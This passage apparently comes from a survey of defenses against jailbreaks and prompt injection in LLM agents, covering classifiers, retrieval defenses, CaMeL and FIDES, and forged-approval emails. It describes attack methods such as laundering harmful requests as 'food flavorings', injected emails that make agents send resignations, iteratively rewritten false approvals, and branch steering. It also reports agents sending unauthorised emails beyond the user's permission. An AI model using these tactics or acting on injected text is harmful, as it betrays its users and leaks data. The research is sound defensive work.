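*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around this arrangement. An attacker can scatter a harmful request through a long piece of code and have the model reassemble it, or have the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". The answer then looks harmless to a classifier that has not seen the request. Such disguises can also make the model less capable. Two attacks that split the request and obscured the answer cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science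 questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

Anthropic's newer classifiers read the answer as the model writes it, together with the conversation so far. This should help against laundered requests, because a useful answer often has to restore some of the meaning the attacker disguised. Similarly, Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal inside models often returned once the answer began.

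Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack four versions of the system. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it worked on at least six of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Computing cost, relative to separate classifiers | Production queries refused |
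|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier if needed | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The version that uses the least compute starts with a probe, a simple calculation on activations that the protected model has already computed. Only about 5.5% of exchanges score high enough on the probe to need the classifier, which takes more compute. The final decision for those exchanges uses a weighted average of the two scores. Zhao and colleagues also built their harmfulness detector on the idea of probing activations.

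During a month of production traffic, this version flagged one query in 2,000, compared with about one in 260 for the original 2025 system. These counts include any correct refusals, so this version may have wrongly refused fewer than one query in 2,000. Mistakes could still be much more common for people who ask legitimate questions about biology or chemistry. The probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the larger classifier did.

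The security gains are less certain than the savings. If a single combined classifier and separate classifiers were equally vulnerable, the combined one would still do at least this well by chance about one time in four, even if every attempt were independent. The target questions and the protected models also changed between some of the tests. Nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions against the version with the probe, despite about 1,700 hours of trying. Experts outside the paid programme did find such jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers.

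These classifiers benefit from covering a subject where a developer can list the harmful answers in advance. A recommendation to buy valves from Corvane would not be on such a list, since it is harmful only because the reason for it is false.

### Checking a claim against a reference

To judge whether a claim is true, a defense needs something to compare it with. The factory's assistant could look up Aldmoor in the supplier register and reject the forum post if the register lists a valid certificate. The attacker can't change the register entry by wording or explaining the lie better. In Bronder's experiment, a model with a reliable lookup tool never gave the false colour code. Alber and colleagues caught most harmful medical answers by checking them against a biomedical database.

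Many claims, such as a traveller's complaint that a tour boat leaked last week, are not in any register. A system can compare such a claim with what the model learned in training, but Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRA-RAG* that this works poorly when the model knows little about the subject. People are especially likely to need retrieved documents on those subjects.

The alternative is to look for independent support, as in the corroboration rule that Zendel and colleagues gave their travel agents. Deciding which sources are independent is difficult.

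### Five pages with one origin

Suppose five web pages report that Aldmoor's certificate has lapsed. Before reading them, the assistant puts the chance of a lapse at 5%. A page that reports independently is four times as likely to report a lapse if there was one than if there was not. After n independent reports,

odds of a lapse = (0.05 / 0.95) × 4ⁿ

Five independent reports give odds of about 54 to 1, or a probability of 98%. But if four of the pages copied the fifth without checking, they add no evidence, because they would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true. In that case n is 1 and the probability is only 17%. An assistant that counted pages would drop Aldmoor, but counting origins would give it good reason to check the register first.

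*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested whether models make this distinction. Each of 100 scenarios contained five pages about an invented fact, such as the founding date of a fictional place. All five pages relied on one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post whose author admitted to guessing. Another 96 scenarios were controls, in which at least two independent primary records supported the same claim. A model should present the claim as established only in the controls.

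They also ran a stricter test with 100 pairs of scenarios. Every page was in the same neutral style, and the two scenarios in a pair differed only in two citations, which determined whether the pages depended on one origin or two. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each model presented the claim as established.

| Model | Weak origin | Control | Neutral pages, one origin | Neutral pages, two origins |
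|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 70 | 100 | 72 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 100 | 89 | 100 |
| Qwen3 30B | 53 | 97 | 76 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| o3 | 5 | 100 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 100 | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 79 | 53 | 62 |
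| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 92 | 0 | 50 |

Seven models treated the echoes as corroboration in 29–96% of the weak-origin scenarios, and five did so in 0–5%. Those five accepted 79–100% of the controls, so general caution does not explain their low rates. But the wording of the origin often showed that it was weak, for example by admitting a guess, and a model could notice this without tracing any citations. When Jiao and colleagues removed that cue, only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.8 responded strongly to the number of origins. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 2% of the weakly supported claims but 68% of claims with a single neutral origin. An attacker could exploit this by stating the original lie confidently.

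A model that is given the citation structure may still not use it. In a test on 30 of the weak-origin scenarios, GPT-4o mini presented the claim as established in 22 when it had a graph of which pages cited which. It did so in 6 when it was told where the citations ended, and in none when it was given an explicit verdict on the claim's provenance.

A model can also reach a correct verdict and then lose it when it summarises the pages. GPT-4o recognised 97 of the 100 weak origins when asked directly, but when it answered using only its own written summary, it presented 76 of the claims as established. Attaching its verdict to the summary reduced this to 3. When given correct verdicts from Claude Opus, four OpenAI models rejected every weakly supported claim and accepted every control. The defense still depends on the accuracy of the model that traces the sources, because the four models also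 followed incorrect verdicts. They presented the claim as established in 159 of 164 cases where a weaker model had wrongly labelled the sources independent.

Tracing is also easier in LaunderBench than on the web, because every page in the benchmark lists the other pages it cites. An attacker who posts the same lie under five names would leave out the citations. A defense would then have to infer copying from publication dates and similar wording, which honest sources may share too.

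### Retrieval defenses with guarantees

Some defenses have a proven limit on the damage that a limited number of planted documents can do. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which has a model answer the question separately from each small group of passages. One version counts how many answers contain each keyword and writes a final answer from the common keywords. A planted passage can affect only its own group's answer, so it can add at most one to a keyword's count.

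On a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack. For 38% of the questions, the answer was provably correct whatever a small number of planted passages contained. Xiang and colleagues mostly tested one planted passage among ten. The method works only when genuine passages that address the question outnumber planted ones.

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) count agreement differently in *ReliabilityRAG*. A model answers from each document alone, and a second model marks pairs of answers that contradict each other. The software then keeps the largest set of documents with no contradictions, with ties going to documents higher in the search results. They prove that the chance of keeping a planted document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows, provided that at most a fifth are planted and the contradiction test makes few errors.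 For two honest documents, the chance of a false contradiction must satisfy

ε₁ < μ / m, with μ < ½

where m is the number of honest documents. With eight honest documents and two planted ones, the error rate must be below 6.25%. With 40 honest and ten planted, it must be below 1.25%. The model that Shen and colleagues use makes errors on about 9% of pairs in a standard benchmark, although these include other kinds of error. The proof also holds only when the number of documents is large enough, and the limit on errors gets stricter as that number grows.

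PRA-RAG, the method by Tan and colleagues, compares every combination of n passages from the K that the search returned. It converts each combination into a list of numbers and looks for the one at the centre of the tightest cluster containing more than half of them. The guarantee requires most combinations to be free of planted passages. If ε passages are planted, this means

C(K − ε, n) > ½ C(K, n)

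where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With ten passages in combinations of three, one planted passage leaves 84 of 120 combinations clean, but two leave only 56, which is too few. Combinations of two would tolerate two planted passages.

On MS MARCO, with 20% of the retrieved passages planted, PRA-RAG reduced attack success to 1% and answered 71% of questions correctly. Tan and colleagues prove only a limit on how far planted passages can shift the numerical representation that the model receives, and a small shift does not guarantee a correct answer. To show that the chosen combination lies among the clean ones, they also assume that clean and planted passages are far enough apart in this representation.

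All three methods count each passage separately, even when several repeat the same source. Suppose a search returns five pages that repeat the lie about Aldmoor and two that independently report a valid certificate. Even with a perfect contradiction test, ReliabilityRAG would keep the five copies and discard the two true reports. Its proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that false documents are a minority. Shen and colleagues consider that assumption reasonable for web search, because search companies have spent decades making it hard to push many pages to the top of the results. It is less reasonable for a forum where anyone can post, or when honest site owners repeat the lie without checking it.

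## Defenses that limit what a source can influence

If the assistant may not use the forum to decide whether a certificate is valid, five forum posts that repeat a lie about Aldmoor have no more influence on that decision than one. This kind of defense has to track where each piece of text came from and keep some of that text from affecting some decisions, but it doesn't have to work out who copied whom. Developers can prompt the model to follow these limits, train it to follow them, or build software that enforces them whatever the model does.

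### Marking text and ranking its sources

Spotlighting (Hines et al., 2024) changes how outside text looks in the prompt. The application can put delimiters around a web page, insert a special character between its words, or encode the whole page. The application then tells the model to treat text in this form as material to work on, never as instructions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) classes this as a probabilistic defense, which makes attacks less likely to work but does not rule them out.

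Training can make models follow this distinction more reliably. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy, which trains models to give the system prompt priority over the user, and the user priority over outside text. In SecAlign, from the same year, trainers plant a command in a document and write two answers, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the command. They then train the model to make the first more likely and the second less likely. Meta SecAlign, a 2025 successor, is a complete model trained this way. When Gong and colleagues tested it, attacks that aimed for an error in an otherwise normal answer succeeded far more often than attacks that aimed for a fixed outcome, so the model may have learned mainly to ignore commands that stand out.

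OpenAI now automatically generates the attacks it uses to train its agent. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* describes how it did this for an update to the Atlas browser. An attacking model proposes an injection, a simulator returns the agent's reasoning and actions, and the attacking model revises the text. One attack found this way was an email that made an agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that currently work. The updated agent detected the injection in this email and asked the user what to do.

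An attacker can also adapt to the training. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks defeated a combination of the instruction hierarchy and StruQ, another training method, in 100% of cases. The attacks got past 12 other probabilistic defenses about as easily.

### How often current models obey planted commands

Leading models resist ordinary injections fairly well. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, commands from a 2024 benchmark almost never worked on GPT-5.2. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on an injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious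 instructions.

Whether an attack succeeds can depend more on the setting and the number of attempts than on the model's general resistance. VentureBeat reported figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which several newer models have since replaced. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. On a graphical interface, where the agent works from what is on the screen, 17.8% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1%.

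If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 24 attempts would give a 99% chance of at least one success. The measured rate was still only 78.6% after 200 attempts, so some test cases probably resist almost every attempt while others fail after a few. The average rate for one attempt doesn't show this difference, and an attacker who can choose the target will look for the weak cases.

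### Which instructions the model means to follow

*Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces IntentGuard, which makes the model list the instructions it intends to follow and then checks where each one came from. The model can still read planted commands and even plan to obey them.

The software starts the model's reasoning with a sentence that commits it to making the list of instructions. When the model tries to stop reasoning, the software inserts another sentence that makes it revise the list. The prompt also contains a worked example in which a planted command is missing from the first list but appears in the revised one, because attackers often try to make a model change its decision without disclosing the change. The software then scans the prompt with a sliding window for passages that share most of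 their words with a listed instruction. If it finds a match in an untrusted part, it either asks the user or blanks out the passage and runs the model again.

Kang and colleagues tested IntentGuard against a model that kept rewriting its injections to get past the defense. On AgentDojo, IntentGuard reduced attack success from 72.3% to 9.2% with Qwen3-32B and from 73.1% to 10.4% with gpt-oss-20B. A separate detector built on the same models left success at about 66% with both models. IntentGuard raised no false alarms on harmless tasks. A filter for commands might flag a professor's email because it explains how to submit homework, but IntentGuard ignores those instructions unless the model is about to carry them out. A user who wants the agent to work through a to-do list in an email has to mark the email as trusted.

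The main weakness of this defense is that it depends on the model listing every instruction it follows. Kang and colleagues report that Qwen3-32B followed 10.9% of all instructions without listing them. It followed 30.2% in total, so more than a third of the instructions it followed were missing from the list. Some of these were the user's own instructions, which do no harm if the software misses them.

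A lie can get past IntentGuard even when its list of the instructions the model intends to follow is completely accurate. If a false forum post leads an assistant to drop Aldmoor, the assistant still intends to follow only the buyer's instruction to choose the cheapest certified supplier, which comes from a trusted part of the prompt.

### An agent that plans before it reads

A stricter design keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern, in which a privileged model can use tools and a quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) adds labels and rules to this design. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) illustrates it with the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the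 latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The privileged model sees the request but nothing from the mailbox. It writes a short program that fetches the email, has the quarantined model find Bob's address, and sends a reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, fetches the email and labels it untrusted, because an outsider may have written it.
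3. The quarantined model reads the email and must return something in the form of an email address. The interpreter labels the address untrusted too, since it came from the email.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies the rule for the email tool, which requires a trusted recipient. If the user's settings list the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the user has to approve it.

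If the email contains a command to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, nothing happens, because the only model that reads the command has no tools and the program has no forwarding step. If the email instead gives the attacker's address as Bob's, the program runs as planned until the last step, where only the rule about recipients stops it. Willison's original pattern had no such rule, a flaw that the CaMeL paper pointed out.

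The protection therefore depends on which values the rules cover. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a sample rule for payments:

payment made ⇒ not (recipient untrusted or amount untrusted)

A similar rule for the factory could require that the supplier's name and certificate status both come from the register. CaMeL checks its rules at each tool call. CaMeLoT checks the whole program before any tool runs, so it also supports rules about order, such as requiring a security agent to get approval before it disconnects a computer. If some path through the program breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes that path to the planner, which can then repair the program. The check simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

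### Letting the planner look

CaMeL's planner can't see a tool's result and then decide what to do next. FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time and lets the planner look at untrusted text at a price. Every piece of data carries one label for who may have influenced it and another for who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, written ⊔, the result gets the more restrictive label:

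trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted
{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

The sets in the second line list who may read each piece, so only B and C may read a text made from both pieces.

If a tool returns text less trusted than what the planner has already seen, FIDES stores it and shows the planner only a name for it. The planner can pass the stored text to another tool unread or have a quarantined model extract something from it. The planner can also read the text itself, but FIDES then treats all the planner's later decisions as untrusted and blocks consequential actions such as payments.

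A compromise is to let the planner read only a very small answer. Suppose the user wants a calendar entry if any of three emails contains a meeting request. The quarantined model answers yes or no, and the planner reads that answer. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants, which go to the calendar tool without being shown to the planner. A policy can allow the planner to read the yes or no because it carries only one bit, too little to hold a command.

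However, even a one-bit answer can be false. If the quarantined model uses the forum to determine whether Aldmoor has a valid certificate, the attacker only needs to change the answer from yes to no. Limiting the size of an answer therefore protects an agent much better against instruction injection than against false claims.

Costa and colleagues ran a standard set of AgentDojo attacks on agents using GPT-4o. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its checks turned off, and none with the checks on. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

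| Environment | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four environments, the ordinary agent completed 84% of its tasks, the same agent with checks 42%, and FIDES 50%. The checks alone also stopped every attack, so the advantage of FIDES is that it completes more tasks with those checks in place. Some failures were intended, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Others came from GPT-4o's errors with stored names. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

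The count of zero also depends on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, but Costa and colleagues removed such cases after inspecting them. Across the agents they tested, the removed cases included attacks that the checks had blocked, actions that the policy allowed, and attacks that changed a text without changing what the agent did.

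### What the guarantees leave out

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) states the underlying guarantee that changing untrusted data cannot change any value the system recognises as trusted. This guarantee holds only if the labels and rules are right. In the paper's version of the email task, the rule requires a trusted subject and body but allows an untrusted recipient, so the guarantee covers the subject and body but an attacker can still redirect the message.

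The same gap can let a false amount through. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in the latest email, the amount has to come from the email. A rule that forbids untrusted amounts makes the agent stop and ask, while a rule that permits them lets whoever wrote the bill choose the amount, and neither rule checks whether the user owes it.

A trusted label doesn't settle that question either. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the account password if there was a suspicious transaction. FIDES treated amounts as trusted and descriptions as untrusted, and the planner classified a transaction as suspicious because its amount was large, without opening the description. Even if the bank records every amount correctly, anyone who can send the user money chooses the amount, and could perhaps trigger the password change by sending a large one.

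A biased written answer is harder still to stop. FIDES allows an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague because the user chose both the action and the recipient. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that one of the emails could make the quarantined model write an empty summary. They suggest a stricter rule that also requires the content to be trusted. But a summary of untrusted emails is always untrusted, so the agent could never send one without help. FIDES also treats answers to the user as inconsequential and checks only tool calls. If an assistant recommends LocalGems because of an invented hazard, it calls no tool, so FIDES doesn't check the recommendation. Kang and colleagues similarly argue that rule-based systems in general offer little protection against misinformation or phishing links in an email summary.

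Labels can also fail to reflect untrusted influence. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, accepts a criticism from *The LLMbda Calculus* that a value may stay trusted although it depends on an untrusted condition. Suppose the valve assistant's program sets the supplier to Corvane, then changes it to Aldmoor if the forum indicates that Aldmoor's certificate is valid. The attacker's lie makes the condition false, so the line that changes the supplier never runs. "Corvane" keeps the trusted label it had when the planner wrote it, even though the choice of supplier depended on the forum.

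*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner has to prepare for many situations in advance, so its programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks. An attacker can use false information to push the agent down a branch that its own plan allows, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, most of the computer-use programs have a routine step for dismissing cookie notices. An attacker can put a fake notice in an advertisement, and the agent clicks it and lands on the attacker's site. Rules on values are hard to apply here because a click at some position on a screen has no fixed meaning. Foerster and colleagues instead cross-checked what the model saw against the page's code or a second model's reading,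 but they also built attacks that target the weaknesses of both checks.

### How often the user has to decide

When a check fails, the agent can give up or ask the user. Too many requests cause what CaMeL's designers call user fatigue, which Willison describes as people saying yes to everything. Kolluri and colleagues argue that strict systems should get credit for asking users less often. Earlier studies compared a protected agent working entirely alone with an unprotected one that, in practice, would need a person to approve each consequential action.

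They counted the approvals that agents running o3-mini needed on completed AgentDojo tasks, and measured the share of tasks the agents could complete without any approvals.

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only when a check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

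Prudentia extends FIDES by giving the planner access to the labels and rules, so it can take them into account when planning. The planner can also ask the user to vouch for a text instead of approving each action. If an email contains ten tasks, the user approves the email once and the agent carries out the tasks without asking about each one.

That saves nine interruptions, but the user vouches for everything in the email, including a line an attacker may have added. These counts come from harmless tasks and assume the user approves every request. The security claim depends on the same user stopping every attack, which is least likely when requests are frequent and nearly always harmless.

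### Cutting the path to a dangerous action

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) starts from the observation that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. Its example is an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. The email launders a command to send an employee's details to a compliance system by placing it among ordinary tasks in what reads like a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. It justifies the command with a false claim that the assistant has full authorisation to carry it out. The attack worked in 50% of tests with one user request.

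OpenAI concludes that developers should assume some of these emails will work and limit the damage, because a filter would have to detect lies. An attack needs a source, meaning a way to influence the agent, and a sink, meaning a capability that is dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending data to a third party. The developer can leave the source open and guard the sink. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can grant refunds. Some customers will successfully lie to the worker, so the company's software caps the refund, which limits the loss even if nobody detects the lie. With a limit of $1,000, the buyer in the marketplace example could not get the $1,074.99 he falsely claimed, but he could still get $999 instead of the $899.99 he was owed.

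Safe Url applies this idea to links in ChatGPT. It looks for cases where opening an address would send a third party something the assistant learned in the conversation. In those cases, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the address and tells the agent to find another way. It also covers page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, and searches and page visits in Deep Research. The mechanism interrupts users, prevents the agent from opening some links, and leaves users to judge whether a particular piece of information is safe to send. OpenAI describes such cases as rare because its models usually refuse first, but its post doesn't report how often the mechanism interrupts users or misses leaks. Safe Url also guards only one kind of sink. An order for Corvane's valves need not reveal any secret, so the factory would need a separate control on purchases.

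The Decoder objected to the comparison with human fraud when OpenAI made it earlier, in connection with Atlas. It argued that scams exploit inattention, trust and time pressure, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw, which is that a language model cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from an attacker's. People can also learn to recognise scams, but only the developer can repair the model. The Decoder therefore thinks the comparison shifts responsibility to users, and doubts that agents are fit for banking or confidential documents while the flaw remains.

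The technical objection is strong for instruction injection and forged records, where the model mistakes one source for another as few people would. It is weaker for false claims, because an assistant that correctly identifies a review as a stranger's and still relies on it makes much the same mistake as a tourist who believes the review. The caps and blocked links in the March 2026 post address part of the criticism about responsibility, since the company builds those controls. Confirmation requests still leave the final decision to the user, and OpenAI also advised Atlas users to check those requests carefully, browse while logged out where possible, and avoid broad instructions.

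Attackers can also practise more easily on a model than on a person. A clerk who has caught a caller lying will be more careful with the next call, but an attacker can try hundreds of versions of a message on a model that retains nothing between attempts, then use the best one on everybody whose agent runs that model. This strengthens the case for guarding sinks, because a cap on refunds is as hard to exceed on the 200th attempt as on the first.

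## When a true claim and a false one look the same

A cap on refunds limits how much a lie can cost, but the agent still has to decide whether to pay the refund. A customer with a damaged camera and a customer who invented the damage can send the same message, and an agent with no other information will treat them alike. Sahar Abdelnabi and Eugene Bagdasarian argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that an attacker can always construct a context in which a forbidden action looks legitimate.

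### An email that claims approval

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian start from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. A doctor may see a patient's test results, for example, but may not pass them to the patient's employer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same test to agents' actions, such as sending an email.

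In one example, a finance coordinator named Lina Davis asks an employee named Alex for a form due that day. She adds that Alex's email assistant already has clearance to send expense confirmations under her department's standing procedure. Alex has only asked the assistant to summarize pending travel and finance emails. Five parameters describe what happens if the assistant sends the confirmation anyway.

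| Parameter | Question | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who sends the information? | Alex, through the assistant |
| Recipient | Who receives it? | Davis |
| Subject | Whom is it about? | Alex |
| Information type | What kind of information is it? | Confirmation of an expense claim |
| Transmission principle | On what condition may it be sent? | Prior clearance, according to Davis |

Only the last entry is false. Davis's sentence contains no command, so an assistant could correctly treat it as data and still act on it. An attacker can also leave the parameters accurate and argue that the norms permit the action, or put a permitted request and a forbidden one in the same message.

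### Pairs that differ in one clause

To test detectors, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a language model write pairs of emails. One email in each pair contains a false claim of approval, and the other has a neutral clause in its place, such as an invitation to let the assistant reply. The two emails are about the same length and both mention an assistant, so a detector can't use either feature to identify the attack.

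The injection classifiers had AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. Even the best one would score a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless email only 59 times in 100.

The clause may be detectable despite the low scores. In this set, every attack but no harmless email claims existing approval, so a classifier trained to look for such claims might do well on this test. It would do worse in an office, where colleagues often mention real approvals.

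They also gave the emails to Meta SecAlign, the model trained to resist injected commands. When the user had not authorised a reply, Meta SecAlign sent one in 88.2% of cases, compared with 54.0% for its base model. With neutral emails, which contained no lie, the rates were 85.1% and 49.8%, so the false claim added only three or four percentage points. Replying without authorisation is a serious failure to respect the limits of the user's request, but these results are weak evidence that the training made the model more gullible.

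### Rewriting the claim until it works

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did far better on the original emails, sending an unauthorised email in one of 150 sampled scenarios (0.67%). Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then had another copy of the model rewrite the emails, using feedback from a judge model on how the assistant had interpreted each attempt. With three runs of up to 15 attempts per scenario, the attack succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios.

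The number of attempts explains only part of the increase, because the attacker's first email already worked in 61.4% of cases. The attacker's instructions recommended making the approval look like the user's own earlier words instead of the sender's report of them. In one recorded run, the assistant at first pointed out that the user had given it no such approval. After the attacker rewrote the message, the assistant treated a forged statement as the user's own.

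The assistant was therefore wrong about who had given the approval, much as the coding agents that Choi and colleagues tested were wrong about who had written a forged post. An assistant that could search the user's sent mail might have caught the forgery, but this one had no way to check. Its instructions were also to send emails directly when appropriate and not to ask first.

Without further changes, the best emails also fooled Gemini 3 Pro 92.6% of the time, GPT-5.2 89.3% and GPT-5.4 63.3%. In a separate test, the attacker was supposed to argue only that replying was right, for instance because a delay would harm the user. This rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but worked on GPT-5.2 79.0% of the time. In some of those successes, the attacker broke the rules by claiming the user's approval, so the figure overstates how well argument alone works.

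### Learning the limits of a permission

An agent can also overstep without an attacker, because users rarely spell out what they have not allowed. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 300 scenarios in which a user lets an agent handle certain requests from a colleague, and the colleague later asks for something outside that permission. In some runs, the agent had first handled up to ten permitted requests. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent carried out the unpermitted request instead of referring it to the user.

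| Model | No earlier requests | With earlier requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2 | 24.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2 | 24.5 |

The models carried out more than 90% of permitted requests in both conditions, so they had not simply begun refusing requests in general. But some of the counted errors are debatable. In one scenario, a manager lets the assistant "make or update tasks" for a colleague, who later asks it to mark a task as high priority. The study counts this as outside the permission, although many people would call it an update. The earlier requests in that scenario involved only new tasks and status changes, which hints at what the manager meant. An attacker who could influence those earlier requests could use them to make a later one look normal.

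Another experiment tested the effect of an explicit limit. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's email asked for one permitted internal action and one email to an outsider that the user had not approved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside email in 6% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34%, and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user added one sentence saying that external communication needed their approval, the rates fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. However, a limit that is too broad would also block emails the user wants.

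### Two situations, one probability

The impossibility argument concerns uncertainty that the agent has no means of removing. Suppose an email asks an assistant to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. If this is true, the user would want the assistant to confirm. If an attacker invented it, the user would not. Write everything the assistant can observe as

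O = (z, u)

where z is the evidence it has verified and u is the rest. O includes the user's instructions, the history, every tool result and the outcome of every check. If O is the same in both situations, the assistant must confirm with the same probability q in both:

chance that the attack succeeds = q
chance of blocking the genuine request = 1 − q

The share of attacks that succeed and the share of genuine requests that are blocked always add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. An assistant that confirms the claim 90% of the time lets through 90% of these attacks and blocks 10% of the matching genuine requests. Lowering that rate to 20% stops 80% of the attacks but also blocks 80% of the genuine requests. A more capable model or a person would face the same tradeoff without further evidence.

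The theorem leaves out how often each situation occurs and what each mistake costs, but both are easy to add. Let r be the share of attacks among requests that look the same, A the cost of carrying out an attack and B the cost of blocking a genuine request. The average cost per request is

r q A + (1 − r)(1 − q) B

This is a straight line in q, so either always acting or always refusing is at least as cheap as anything in between. Acting is cheaper when

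r < B / (A + B)

If an attack costs $990 and blocking a legitimate request costs $10, always refusing costs less than always acting once more than 1% of requests are attacks. When 0.5% are attacks, always acting costs an average of $4.95 per request and always refusing costs $9.95. When 2% are attacks, acting costs $19.80 and refusing costs $9.80. But an agent that always acts will attract more attackers, which raises the share of requests that are attacks.

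Asking the user is a third option. If each question costs $2 of the user's time and the user always answers correctly, asking is the cheapest choice when between about 0.2% and 80% of requests are attacks. Users should know what they have approved, but they may not know whether a client is about to leave. They also answer less carefully when an agent asks too often.

### How often the argument applies

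The theorem proves a trade-off for any pair of situations that look identical to an agent, but not that every agent will face such a pair. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge this and note that a trusted check can remove a pair by giving the agent different evidence in each situation. They expect other pairs to remain because attackers can keep inventing contexts and each check covers only some claims. This is plausible, but they do not measure how common such pairs are, so the theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

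Their paired emails are not an example of the theorem either, because the assistant has different evidence in the two cases. The user asks only for a summary in the attack version but authorises replies in the harmless one. An assistant that replied only when the user had asked for replies would handle every pair correctly. The rewritten emails are closer to being ambiguous, since a user might well have told a colleague that the assistant would reply, and the assistant could not check.

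*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a different limit, for defenses that rewrite prompts before the model reads them. If such a defense rewrites similar prompts in similar ways and leaves safe prompts unchanged, it cannot make every output safe. A system can avoid this limit by rejecting some prompts outright, but that does not avoid the limit Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe, because an agent that rejects the attack also rejects the genuine request that looks like it.

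### What a signature settles

Digital signatures can distinguish the true claim from the false one in some of these pairs. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) proposes signing every prompt and keeping a record of the prompts that agents derive from it, so that a derived prompt can add restrictions but never remove them. If the email assistant accepted only signed approvals, a message forged in the user's name would fail the check. Signing is still uncommon. *HDP* (2026), which proposes signed records of what a person has delegated to an agent, cites a 2025 index in which only one of 30 deployed agent systems signed its requests.

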